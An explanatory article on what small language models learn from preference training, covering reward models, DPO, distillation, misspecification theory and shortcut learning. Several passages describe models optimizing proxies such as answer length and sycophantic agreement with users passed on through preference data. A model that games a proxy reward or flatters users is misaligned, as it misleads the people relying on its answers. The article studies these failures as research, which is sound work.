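# What small models learn when trained on value judgments beyond their capacity

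## How value judgments become training signals, and what "beyond capacity" means

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which word, or piece of a word, comes next. Its size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Pretraining on a huge collection of text gives the model grammar and general knowledge, but it does not make its answers honest or considerate. Developers therefore train it further on value judgments, which are verdicts that one answer or action is better than another on grounds such as honesty, care, fairness or helpfulness. The judge may be a person or a much larger model. If the model in training is small, some verdicts may depend on differences it cannot detect, but it will still learn something from them.

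A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". For example, a woman writes that her father can no longer live alone, and that she and her brother disagree about whose house he should move to. One answer sets out a fair way for the siblings to share the work and the costs. A second answer does the same and adds that neither of them seems to have asked the father where he wants to live. The judge chooses the second answer. It is better because it considers a person whose interest everyone had ignored, but this addition also makes it longer.

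Suppose a developer collects a thousand such pairs, and the chosen answer is the longer one in 900 of them. A model that scores answers by length alone will agree with the judge 90% of the time without representing anything about ignored interests. Length is then a proxy, an easily detected feature that correlates with the judged quality in the data and that the model learns instead. Only the other 100 pairs could correct the mistake, but a model that cannot detect an ignored interest cannot distinguish those pairs from labelling errors.

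### From verdict to training signal

Many developers first turn the verdicts into a reward model, a model that gives each answer a score. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, describe the usual construction. The developer takes a language model, removes the final layer that outputs words, and puts in its place a layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number, r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links the scores to the verdicts:

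P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. Training adjusts the model to lower the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all pairs.

This formula uses which answer won but not the reasons, so any feature that differs in the right direction between the two answers will lower the loss. In the example, a model with no information has a loss of 0.69 per pair. A model that can detect only which answer is longer does best by scoring the longer one about 2.2 points higher, which lowers the loss to 0.33. Length alone therefore removes more than half of the loss, even if the model has learned nothing about fathers.

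The reward model then drives reinforcement learning: the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The usual objective is to maximize

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of it from before this stage. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from the copy, and β sets the price of drifting. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. If the reward model has learned a proxy, this stage goes on to optimize the proxy.

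The method that gave their paper its title, DPO, does without the separate reward model. The derivation is short. For any reward r, the best solution to the objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for r yields β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply directly to the language model, with y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one:

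L_DPO = −average of log sigmoid( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The language model's implicit score for an answer is how much more probable the answer has become since training began, scaled by β. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of sigmoid(rejected score − chosen score). A pair that the model already orders correctly by three points has a weight of 0.05, a tied pair 0.5, and a pair in the wrong order by three points 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. The weighting has a drawback for a small model, because pairs it cannot sort keep changing its parameters long after the easy pairs have stopped.

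Some preference pairs are labeled without anyone reading the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model family, combined pairs judged by a GPT model with pairs in which a strong model wrote the chosen answer and a weak model the rejected one. The second kind rests on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which proposes that a model can improve by learning from the difference within a pair even when it could already write answers as good as the chosen one. In one controlled test, DPO on pairs that differed in their number of bold sections taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to write more such sections. This is good evidence that DPO passes on whatever differs within a pair, but also a reason for caution, because the difference here was formatting. The method had little effect in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), where pairs from one strong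 and one weak Qwen3 model changed the average benchmark score of a 1-billion-parameter model by less than 1%.

In imitation, a smaller student model trains without pairs, using either the answers of a stronger teacher or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each next token (a word or piece of a word). Training on a teacher's outputs, probabilities or judgments is called distillation. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained its smaller models this way in two steps. They first learned from answers that larger models had written. They then wrote their own answers, and training moved their token probabilities closer to those of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. The student never trains on verdicts directly, but the verdicts used to train the teacher still affect it. In *Ministral 3* (2026), the French developer Mistral compared a teacher that had been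 through preference training with one that had not. The preference-trained teacher always produced substantially better students, and they kept their advantage after their own preference training.

In AI feedback, people write a rubric or a set of principles, a large model applies it to answers, and the resulting labels or scores feed one of the methods above. For its reasoning models, Mistral had a language model check each answer against a list of criteria and used the fraction satisfied as the reward. The judge can be far larger than the student. *RM-Distiller* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the judgments of GPT-4o and of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. In such setups, the small model often receives a principle only as a number, without the reasoning. Some developers also train on the text of the principles and the reasons for them, and the later section on constitutional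 training covers the results.

### What "small" means, and why the judge is so often large

There is no agreed size limit for a small language model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia, defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, most models under 10 billion parameters met that definition. *Less Is More* (2026), on building a model into a phone app, puts the typical limit at 3 billion, while *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, sets it near 20 billion. Qwen3's smaller dense models range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and Ministral 3 comes in sizes of 3, 8 and 14 billion. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) from Google DeepMind lists models of 2.3, 4.5 and 12 billion. In current practice, "small" can reasonably be taken to mean roughly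 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

What a model of a given size can do changes quickly, though. Google reports that the 2.3-billion-parameter Gemma 4 roughly matches the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on standard benchmarks, with the help of a reasoning step that the older model lacked. A finding about what a 2B model failed to learn a few years ago may not apply to one released this year.

Developers pair a small student with a large judge mostly to save money. According to the Nvidia paper, serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion. The Qwen team reports that distillation produced better small models than the four-stage training it gave its largest models, and took a tenth of the GPU hours. Once a company has a large model, that model's judgments are cheap, so these costs favor a judge much larger than its student.

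A large gap in ability between teacher and student does not always hurt learning. Mistral found a "capacity gap" in pretraining, where its 14-billion-parameter student learned more from a 24-billion-parameter teacher than from a much stronger one. But in the later stages, which involve value judgments, the stronger teacher was more useful.

### What a model may learn instead

The best-documented outcome is that a model learns a proxy, and Wang and colleagues observed this happening with answer length. They trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs built from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Very early in training, the models were 82% accurate on held-out pairs where the chosen answer was longer and 57% accurate where it was shorter. Their predictions also followed length more closely than the human votes did.

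A model may instead learn a default answer, the single response that does best on average across cases it cannot tell apart. Suppose a model cannot distinguish ten medical questions, seven of which call for a warning to see a doctor and three for a plain answer. Its best single response to all ten is the warning. Unlike a proxy such as answer length, which varies from case to case, a default answer stays the same, so researchers can test for it by changing the case.

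A third possibility is that the model memorizes the verdicts on its training pairs and does no better than chance on new ones. Memorization cannot explain the StackExchange figures, because the models were tested on held-out pairs and saw each training pair only once.

Training on preference pairs that a model cannot learn from may also worsen its answers to quite different prompts. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, ranked preference pairs by how badly models trained on other pairs misjudged them. Including the hardest pairs in DPO training lowered overall win rate by 9.4% across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

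Finally, the model may learn part of the judgment. During training, accuracy rose steadily on the StackExchange pairs with a shorter chosen answer and stayed level on the others. Reward models of every size, down to 1.5 billion parameters, got better at marking down answers that contained planted factual errors or missed the question. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not generalize to any of the tests of mathematics, coding or factual knowledge, so it had learned only some of what the voters responded to.

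### Four explanations for a learned proxy

Capacity means what a model can represent and learn, given its size, pretraining and training budget, so "beyond capacity" can describe two situations. In the strict sense, the model cannot represent the judged quality at all, and a proof in the next section shows that its learned reward must then be distorted. In the looser sense, the model could have represented the quality, but its training stopped too soon. A small model may therefore reward length or flattery because it had too little training, not because of its size. Wang and colleagues attribute the early reliance on length to "insufficient" training or limited capability, without separating the two. Their data could support either explanation, because the reliance shrank both with more training and with larger models.

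The other two explanations have nothing to do with capacity. In confounded data, the judged quality and the proxy occur together so often that the labels do not distinguish them, so a model of any size could learn the proxy instead. Real datasets tend to have this problem. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs for Olmo 3, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one.

An inherited bias is a preference for the proxy that the judge or the pretrained model already had. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differed systematically in the values they rewarded, even when trained on the same amount of preference data from the same source. The differences matched those between the two pretrained models. Teachers can also pass on habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive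 Preference Optimization* (2026) traces agreement with the user to preference pairs with neutral content. Sometimes the habit is deliberate. Google included examples of hedging and refusal in Gemma 4's training data to reduce false statements, so a small Gemma model that hedges may be doing what its developers wanted.

Each explanation predicts a different result when an experimenter intervenes.

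| Explanation | Intervention | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot represent the quality | Match the answers in each pair for length, then train for longer | Accuracy stays near chance |
| The model trained too little | Train the same model on more pairs | Accuracy rises where length and quality disagree |
| The data are confounded | Match the answers for length at the same size and budget | The model learns the quality; a larger model trained on the original pairs still shows the proxy |
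| The bias is inherited | Test the judge and the pretrained model before preference training | The proxy is already there |

Comparing models of different sizes is the most common kind of evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. Gao and colleagues found that the share of the data worth training on rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model, and concluded that the remaining pairs exceed the smaller model's capacity. They had already shown that reversing the labels on the hardest pairs or changing the learning rate did not help. But a larger model may also need fewer examples to learn the same distinction, so undertraining could produce the same trend.

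It is easy to mistake a training problem for a limit of model size, as Mistral's 3-billion-parameter model shows. Ordinary training on written-out reasoning left it verbose and repetitive, and some of its answers never ended. Mistral then trained it to match a teacher model's token probabilities, and it became less verbose without any added parameters. A later round of preference training greatly improved the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions on chat benchmarks but did not significantly improve the 3-billion one. That looks like a capacity limit, but Mistral's internal human evaluators preferred the small model after that round, and Mistral also found it more sensitive than the larger versions to its training settings.

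## Theory: the best a learner can do with a difference it cannot see

In experiments such as Mistral's, a model that failed to learn something might have succeeded with other training settings. A theoretical analysis can rule this out by assuming that the judge never errs, the supply of preference pairs is unlimited and training always finds the best parameters. The remaining question is what the best possible student learns when it cannot detect what the judge detected.

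### A student that detects only length

In the example of the two siblings, length agreed with the judge in 90% of pairs. Take a weaker link. A judge always picks the answer that is better in some subtle respect, and that answer is the longer one in 70% of pairs. The student can detect which answer is longer and nothing else, so all it can learn is how many points, w, to give the longer answer. Its average loss is

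L(w) = −0.7 · log sigmoid(w) − 0.3 · log sigmoid(−w)

The loss is lowest where sigmoid(w) = 0.7, at w = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The student then predicts "longer" with probability 0.7 on every pair, and its loss is 0.611, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Because it always favors the longer answer, it agrees with the judge on every pair where the longer answer is better and on no others, which is 70% of pairs.

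Training has worked correctly here, because any other weight would predict the verdicts less well. More pairs from the same source would only fix the weight more firmly at 0.85.

Few real students are completely blind to quality. Suppose the student has a second cue that points to the better answer 60% of the time, whether or not that answer is longer. The best weight for this cue is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. When both cues favor the longer answer, their weights add up to a lead of 1.25 points, and the student gives that answer a probability of 0.78. When the cues disagree, the longer answer's lead shrinks to 0.44 and its probability to 0.61. The loss falls to 0.594 because the student has learned something about quality, but it still chooses the longer answer every time because that answer's probability never drops below one half. Accuracy stays at 70% overall and at 0% where the shorter answer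 is better.

A researcher who counts only right and wrong choices would miss this partial learning, which shows up as a small change in the probabilities. On pairs where the shorter answer is better, the student now gives that answer an average probability of 0.32 instead of 0.30.

The student's choices change only when its perception of quality becomes more reliable than length. At 69% reliability, it still gets every pair wrong where the shorter answer is better. At 71%, it follows its perception whenever the two cues conflict, and it judges 71% of the pairs with a better short answer correctly. A small, steady improvement in perception would therefore look like a new ability appearing suddenly. The jump would be less sharp in real data because length differences vary in size. A small difference may be weak evidence of quality, so the student can start following its perception on those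 pairs at a lower reliability.

If the correlation is removed, so that the longer answer is better in exactly half the pairs, a student that detects only length stays at 50%. (If it must still produce an answer of its own, it does best with a default answer, and a later section gives the formula.) The student with the faint perception scores 60%, whether the better answer is the longer or the shorter one. Because it scored 70% before, a developer who compared the two datasets by accuracy on each dataset's own held-out pairs would prefer the confounded one, where the student's perception of quality never affects its choices.

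### What a misspecified model converges to

Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (*Econometrica*, 1982) showed that the model's estimates still settle on a definite limit as the data grow, but that this limit may not be the quantity the researcher wanted.

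A set of lecture notes, Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), gives the short version of the argument. Let g be the true distribution of the data and f the one the model assigns. With averages over the true distribution,

average of log f = average of log g − KL(g ‖ f)

Training raises the left-hand side. The model cannot affect the average of log g, so training can only do so by reducing the KL term, and it ends at the member of the model's family that is closest to the truth by that measure. In the length example the judge is never uncertain, so log g is zero and the whole loss of 0.611 is the remaining KL term.

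Which fit is closest depends on the mix of data. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2024) discuss this limit, which economists call the pseudo-true value. In one of their examples, a logistic model (the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula) cannot match the observed averages for all kinds of case at once. A natural way to fit it favors common cases and fits rare ones less well. The student's weight of 0.85 is also a pseudo-true value. If the longer answer were better in 55% of pairs, the weight would be 0.20, even though the judge's standard had not changed.

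Andrews and colleagues also find that, within the class of prior beliefs they study, a decision-maker can reasonably treat the pseudo-true value as the truth only if already confident that the misspecification is negligible, and slight changes to those beliefs overturn the conclusion. They propose confidence intervals that widen as the model fits worse. An ordinary reward model lacks this safeguard because it gives each answer a single score, however poorly the model fits.

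The part of the target that a student cannot represent also interferes with learning the rest. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for linear regression, where the student predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. In this setting, the variance of the training noise equals the ordinary label noise plus the squared size of the component the student cannot represent. The length student is in a similar position, because it cannot distinguish the 30% of pairs where the shorter answer is better from random mistakes by the judge. The section on distillation returns to the theory of low-capacity students.

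### When the judge's reason is not in the text

A larger student can detect more of what the text contains, but some of what influenced the judge may not be in the text. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. They imagine a college admissions chatbot that learns from users' preferences. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The reward model receives the answers and the users' preferences but not their incomes, so it learns to give lower scores to answers that mention the grant.

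Suppose 80% of the users are well off and lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain ten points. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 points, yet four in five users vote against the better answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives, regardless of the margin.

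The learned ranking matches average benefit if the hidden factor disturbs every answer's value independently and with the same distribution, as ordinary inattention by the judges might. But no deterministic method, with a model of any size, can recover the ranking by average benefit in every case from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A small model also cannot detect some things that are plainly in the text, such as an ignored interest, and these are as hidden from it as a user's income. The theorem does not cover limited capacity, though, because it allows the learned score to be any function of the answers.

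Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose detecting the problem with reward models that predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested this on a public dataset in which judges chose the more helpful answer in some pairs and the more harmless one in others. The model trained on both kinds had no information about which kind each pair was. Visible features explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness pairs alone and 77% on the harmlessness pairs alone, but only 53% on the mixture. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the prompts designed to elicit one. For a model that scored each answer by the bottom of its predicted range, the figure was 13%, though it was slightly less accurate about helpfulness (66% against 68%).

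### How DPO can reverse a preference

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, apply White's analysis to DPO. DPO's implicit scores depend on how much more probable each answer has become, and a model with a limited number of parameters can produce only some sets of them. Call the collection of all the sets it can produce R. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO settles on

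the r in R that minimizes Σ n(a, a′) · KL( P_true(a beats a′) ‖ P_r(a beats a′) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers to all prompts and n(a, a′) is the number of times the data compare a with a′. If the true reward lies in R, DPO finds it. If it does not, the learned reward must differ from the true one, and the comparison counts decide in what way. For a language model the true reward will typically lie outside R, because the possible prompts and answers far outnumber the parameters.

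Being outside R need not matter much if the distance is small. Gopalan and colleagues show how badly things can go with a case that has one prompt and three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. At the start θ is zero and all three are equally likely. A can be thought of as a cautious answer, B as a bold one and C as a middling one, with θ controlling how cautious the model is. Raising θ makes A more likely relative to C and B less likely, while lowering it does the reverse. No value of θ ranks the answers correctly, because C is the worst answer but always stays between the other two.

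The implicit scores are βθ for A, −βθ for B and 0 for C, apart from a shared constant. Suppose nearly all the data compare A with C. A is one point better than C, and DPO reproduces this gap exactly by setting βθ to 1. But that puts B at −1, in last place, although B is the best of the three. The table shows what the formula gives for this mix of data and two others.

| Comparison | True probability | Learned, mostly A–C pairs | Learned, equal numbers | Learned, mostly A–B pairs |
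|---|---|---|---|---|
| B beats A | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| A beats C | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| B beats C | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Training on mostly A–C pairs makes the model worse. With β at 10, its average true reward falls from 2.00 to 1.97. The drop is small because a high β keeps the model near its starting point, but it happens even though the data is correct and unlimited. B drops below A once A–C pairs are about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds. A real dataset could plausibly be that imbalanced, since some kinds of answer appear together far more often than others.

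Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which gives every answer in the training data an extra score δ of its own. The loss for a pair becomes

−log sigmoid( r(y_w) − r(y_l) + δ_w − δ_l )

plus a penalty. The extra scores absorb the part of the true reward that the model cannot express, and the penalty stops them from absorbing anything that should change the model. In the three-answer case, the best reachable position of the dial gives A, B and C scores of −0.5, 0.5 and 0. Subtracting these from the true rewards leaves 2.5, 2.5 and 1. This remainder raises A and B equally, so it is no reason to turn the dial either way, and δ can hold all of it. The comparison counts then no longer affect the result.

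The corrected model makes B the most likely answer, as it should, but still ranks C above A. AuxDPO finds the best value for the model's single adjustable parameter but does not give the model a second one.

AuxDPO beat DPO in every test on three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI-judged answers. Compared with its starting point, the smallest, a Qwen3 model, was 8% less accurate on the RewardBench 2 preference test after DPO and 18% more accurate after AuxDPO. These results fit the theory but are weak evidence that misspecification caused DPO's worse results. AuxDPO's free score for each answer could also absorb labeling errors, which would help even a model with enough capacity. The proof that AuxDPO works also assumes a large β.

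### A weak reward model or a weak policy

DPO uses one model both to represent what the judge prefers and to write the answers. The two-stage method uses a separate reward model to represent the preferences, so either model could be too limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens in each case, again assuming unlimited data and perfect training. The paper calls the model that writes the answers the policy.

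If both models are capable enough, the two methods reach the same ideal result. If only the policy is too limited, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. The reward model learns the true reward, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy the limited model can represent. DPO can miss that policy, as it did with the three answers, sometimes even when fresh comparisons are collected during training. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage because it learns directly from the verdicts, while the reward model loses information that later training cannot restore. When both are too limited, either method can do better.

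In theory, therefore, a developer who trains a small student but can use a large reward model should use the two-stage method. Using a small reward model to train a large policy puts the distortion into the reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes such a reward as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature. It constructs a case where reinforcement learning lowers the rate of acceptable answers even though the reward predicted the verdicts well in training.

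Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to fall short than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy chooses one token at a time. To match the ideal, it must estimate at every token how good the finished answer is likely to be, given everything the original model might write next. In the siblings example, a reward model can check whether the answer mentions the father's wishes, while the ideal policy has to favor openings that tend to lead to that mention.

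This can also increase the amount of data needed. Suppose the reward depends on only k of d features. For a task with two-token answers, Shi and colleagues show that a reward model's error can shrink as fast as k · log(d)/n with n pairs, while DPO's error cannot shrink faster than d/n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model needs roughly a third as many pairs to reach the same error, ignoring constants. Achieving the reward model's rate requires limiting how many features it may use, and the computationally efficient method for doing so has a weaker guarantee.

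They checked the main predictions with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. This limits what training can change but keeps the size, pretraining and data the same, so it is a cleaner test than comparing models of different sizes. With the weakened policy, the two-stage method outperformed DPO, as predicted. DPO did better when the reward model was the weak one. This second result is harder to interpret because the strong and weak reward models differed in information as well as capacity. The strong one was the model that defined the correct scores, while the weak one had to learn from labeled pairs with most of its layers frozen.

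### What the network finds easy

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute one explanation for DPO's weakness, that a model must learn to write good answers before it can recognize them. They used DPO's loss to train the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to recognize routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. It ranked 99.3% of new pairs of routes correctly but could not produce a single correct route. This does not contradict Shi and colleagues, whose claim concerns matching the ideal policy, which is much harder than putting two finished answers in the right order.

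Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to DPO's dependence on exact wording. They compared DPO's implicit scores with those of an ordinary reward model built on the same language model and trained on the same pairs with the same loss. When training raises the score of a chosen answer, an ordinary reward model also raises the scores of other answers with similar internal states, and these answers tend to have similar meanings. DPO's scores also depend on the specific tokens, so raising the score of one answer can lower the score of a paraphrase.

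In one experiment, models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters were trained, either as ordinary reward models or with DPO, to prefer four phrases that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement. Both kinds ranked the original phrases perfectly, but on paraphrases the ordinary reward models were still 100% accurate and the DPO-trained ones about 2% accurate. The ordinary reward models' accuracy shows that models of this size can represent the difference between agreeing and disagreeing, so limited capacity does not explain why DPO learned the wording instead. The effect was milder in realistic tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters. There, DPO's scores were less accurate than the ordinary reward models' on paraphrased and translated answers, but as accurate or more so when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The proof assumes that training leaves the internal states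 fixed. The experiments did not impose this, but their results still agreed with the proof.

The calculations in this section could not have predicted that choice, because they depend only on how well a feature predicts the verdict. Suppose that in the 70% example the longer answer is always also the one that hedges more. The student could put a weight of 0.85 on length, put it on hedging, or split it between the two, and the loss would be 0.611 in every case. These students would behave identically on the training data but disagree when comparing a short answer full of hedges with a long, direct one. Which student a developer gets depends on which feature the network learns more easily, and researchers can test that with data in which two features predict the label equally well.

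## Laboratory studies of which features networks learn first

Researchers can find out which of two equally predictive features a network learns by training it on data where the two always occur together, then testing it on examples that have only one of them. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this with a grammatical feature and a simple word feature in *Learning Which Features Matter*. The grammatical feature was whether the main verb ends in "ing", as in "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not in "Cats who are eating mice purr". The other was whether the sentence contains the word "the". In training, every sentence labeled 1 had both features and every sentence labeled 0 had neither, so either rule gave the right label. Each test sentence had one feature without the other. A network that had learned the grammatical rule would label all the test sentences correctly, while one that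 looked for "the" would get them all wrong.

A wrong label on the test could also mean that the network cannot detect the grammatical feature at all. Warstadt and colleagues therefore trained each network on each feature alone as a control. If a network passes the control and still labels sentences by whether they contain "the", lack of capacity cannot be the reason.

### Shortcuts and the bias toward simplicity

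Most of the basic experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used image classifiers or language models that are tiny by today's standards. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought together failures that several fields had studied under different names. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In its demonstration, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. The training images always showed stars in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer predicted the shape. The paper also describes a pneumonia detector that recognized which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and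 relied on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules over complex ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 test by Shah and colleagues. Each image combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to determine the label. Every network they trained used only the digit, even when they made the networks larger or combined several. The 2026 paper analyzes how networks' weights develop and finds networks that do use the photographs.

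### Ease of extraction against predictive power

In Shah's test, the two halves predicted the label equally well. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, tested what happens when the easier feature is the worse predictor. They distinguished a feature's predictivity, the probability that it indicates the correct label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. In their artificial data, a core feature was right 90% of the time and a shortcut 85% of the time, but the shortcut's contribution to the input was up to 64 times as large. The networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and when it was amplified enough, they relied on it more than on the core feature. This bias grew with the number of layers.

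Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for wide networks with two layers, using several approximations. A network with the common ReLU nonlinearity is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

a · μ

where a is the feature's amplification and μ measures how far apart it places the two classes. A 90% predictive feature has a μ of 1.28 and an 85% predictive one a μ of 1.04, so the weaker feature wins once its amplification is about 1.24 times as large. In a purely linear network, amplification makes no difference.

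The best possible student in the previous section gave length exactly the weight the verdicts justified. A real network may give it more if length is easier to extract than quality. Hermann and colleagues found that networks classifying photographs of birds relied on the land or water background more than its predictive value warranted. Removing the background's color made the networks more accurate on birds in the "wrong" setting.

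Warstadt and colleagues studied how pretraining changes such preferences. They pretrained twelve versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the released version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They paired each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features, making 20 tasks. Most models passed most of the controls, even after little pretraining, but the twelve new models generally followed the surface feature. Only the released version followed the grammatical feature with any regularity, and it often failed to.

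They then replaced a small share of the training sentences with ones where only the grammatical feature matched the label. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to relying on the grammatical feature when these counterexamples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the data. Models pretrained on 10 or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million had not fully switched at 1%. The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the amount of pretraining, because the team chose a model size separately for each amount of text.

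Most models relied on grammar rather than sentence length, even without counterexamples to the length rule in their training data, although they relied heavily on capitalization. The reliance on length that Wang and colleagues found in reward models may therefore come more from the preference data than from a general bias of language models. However, telling a long answer from a short one may be easier than judging whether a sentence exceeds a certain number of words.

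The same trade-off appears in reinforcement learning. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. In one task, the model was rewarded for positive text if the prompt contained a rating above 6 out of 10, and for negative text otherwise. The high ratings were preceded by the word "review", which was irrelevant to the reward. The model learned to disregard the word only when prompts that contained it without a high rating made up 5% of the data. The required share was 1% when the relevant feature was easier to detect, and 50% when it was harder, in a task involving whitespace counts.

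In the whitespace task, frequent counterexamples also caused the model to start failing on prompts where both features were present. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. When half the prompts contain only the irrelevant feature, negative text is correct for three-quarters of all prompts. Counterexamples to a shortcut may thus push a model toward a default answer if it has trouble extracting the real feature.

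### Does a larger network use shortcuts less?

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found cases where larger networks relied more on shortcuts than smaller ones did. They trained networks of increasing width to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Few of the blond people were men, so gender was a useful shortcut. To counteract it, the researchers gave the rare groups extra weight in training. The narrowest network had an error of 25.6% on the group where it did worst. The widest networks labeled every training image correctly but got more than 60% of new images of blond men wrong, even though their average error was lower.

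Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to memorization. A network large enough to fit all its training data must memorize every example that its general rule gets wrong, and they propose that training favors the rule that leaves the fewest to memorize. In one of their artificial datasets, a shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of the 3,000 examples, which left 300 to memorize. The real feature was noisy, and even the best use of it would have left about 480, so by their account training would favor the shortcut. If the shortcut had agreed with the label only half the time, it would have left 1,500, and in that balanced condition larger networks did better than smaller ones. They also balanced the celebrity photographs, discarding more than 96% of the images to make the groups equal in size, and a large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1%.

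In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained networks without the extra weight on rare groups, since developers often do not know which groups are rare. Larger networks then did no worse on those groups than smaller ones. Size helped pretrained networks on the bird photographs and on a language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the birds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had about 18% less worst-group error than one with 18 layers. Networks trained from scratch did not improve with size. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) similarly reports that size can harm performance on rare groups but generally helps when combined with suitable pretraining and balanced classes.

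Language models can also pick up shortcuts from a prompt, without any change to their parameters. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, put four labeled reviews in a prompt and added an irrelevant word or sentence to those with one label. They then added it to test reviews with the opposite label. On one set of movie reviews, the irrelevant word lowered the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model by 0.8 points and that of a 13-billion-parameter one by 20.6 points. But with an irrelevant sentence in product reviews, the larger model lost 34.6 points and the smaller one 58.6. The word barely changed the accuracy of the smallest GPT-2, but that accuracy had been near 50% from the start, so the model had probably learned little from the examples. Where larger models lost more accuracy, it may be partly because they are better at picking up any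 pattern in a prompt.

These findings are compatible because size affects several things at once. In the first section's thousand preference pairs, the longer answer won 900 times. A model that cannot detect an ignored interest has no alternative to length, and more parameters or better pretraining can help it detect one. If a model can already detect an ignored interest, the 100 exceptions push it to use that feature, because they keep adding to the loss as long as it relies on length. But if the model has enough spare capacity to memorize those 100 pairs, they stop adding to the loss and no longer push it away from length.

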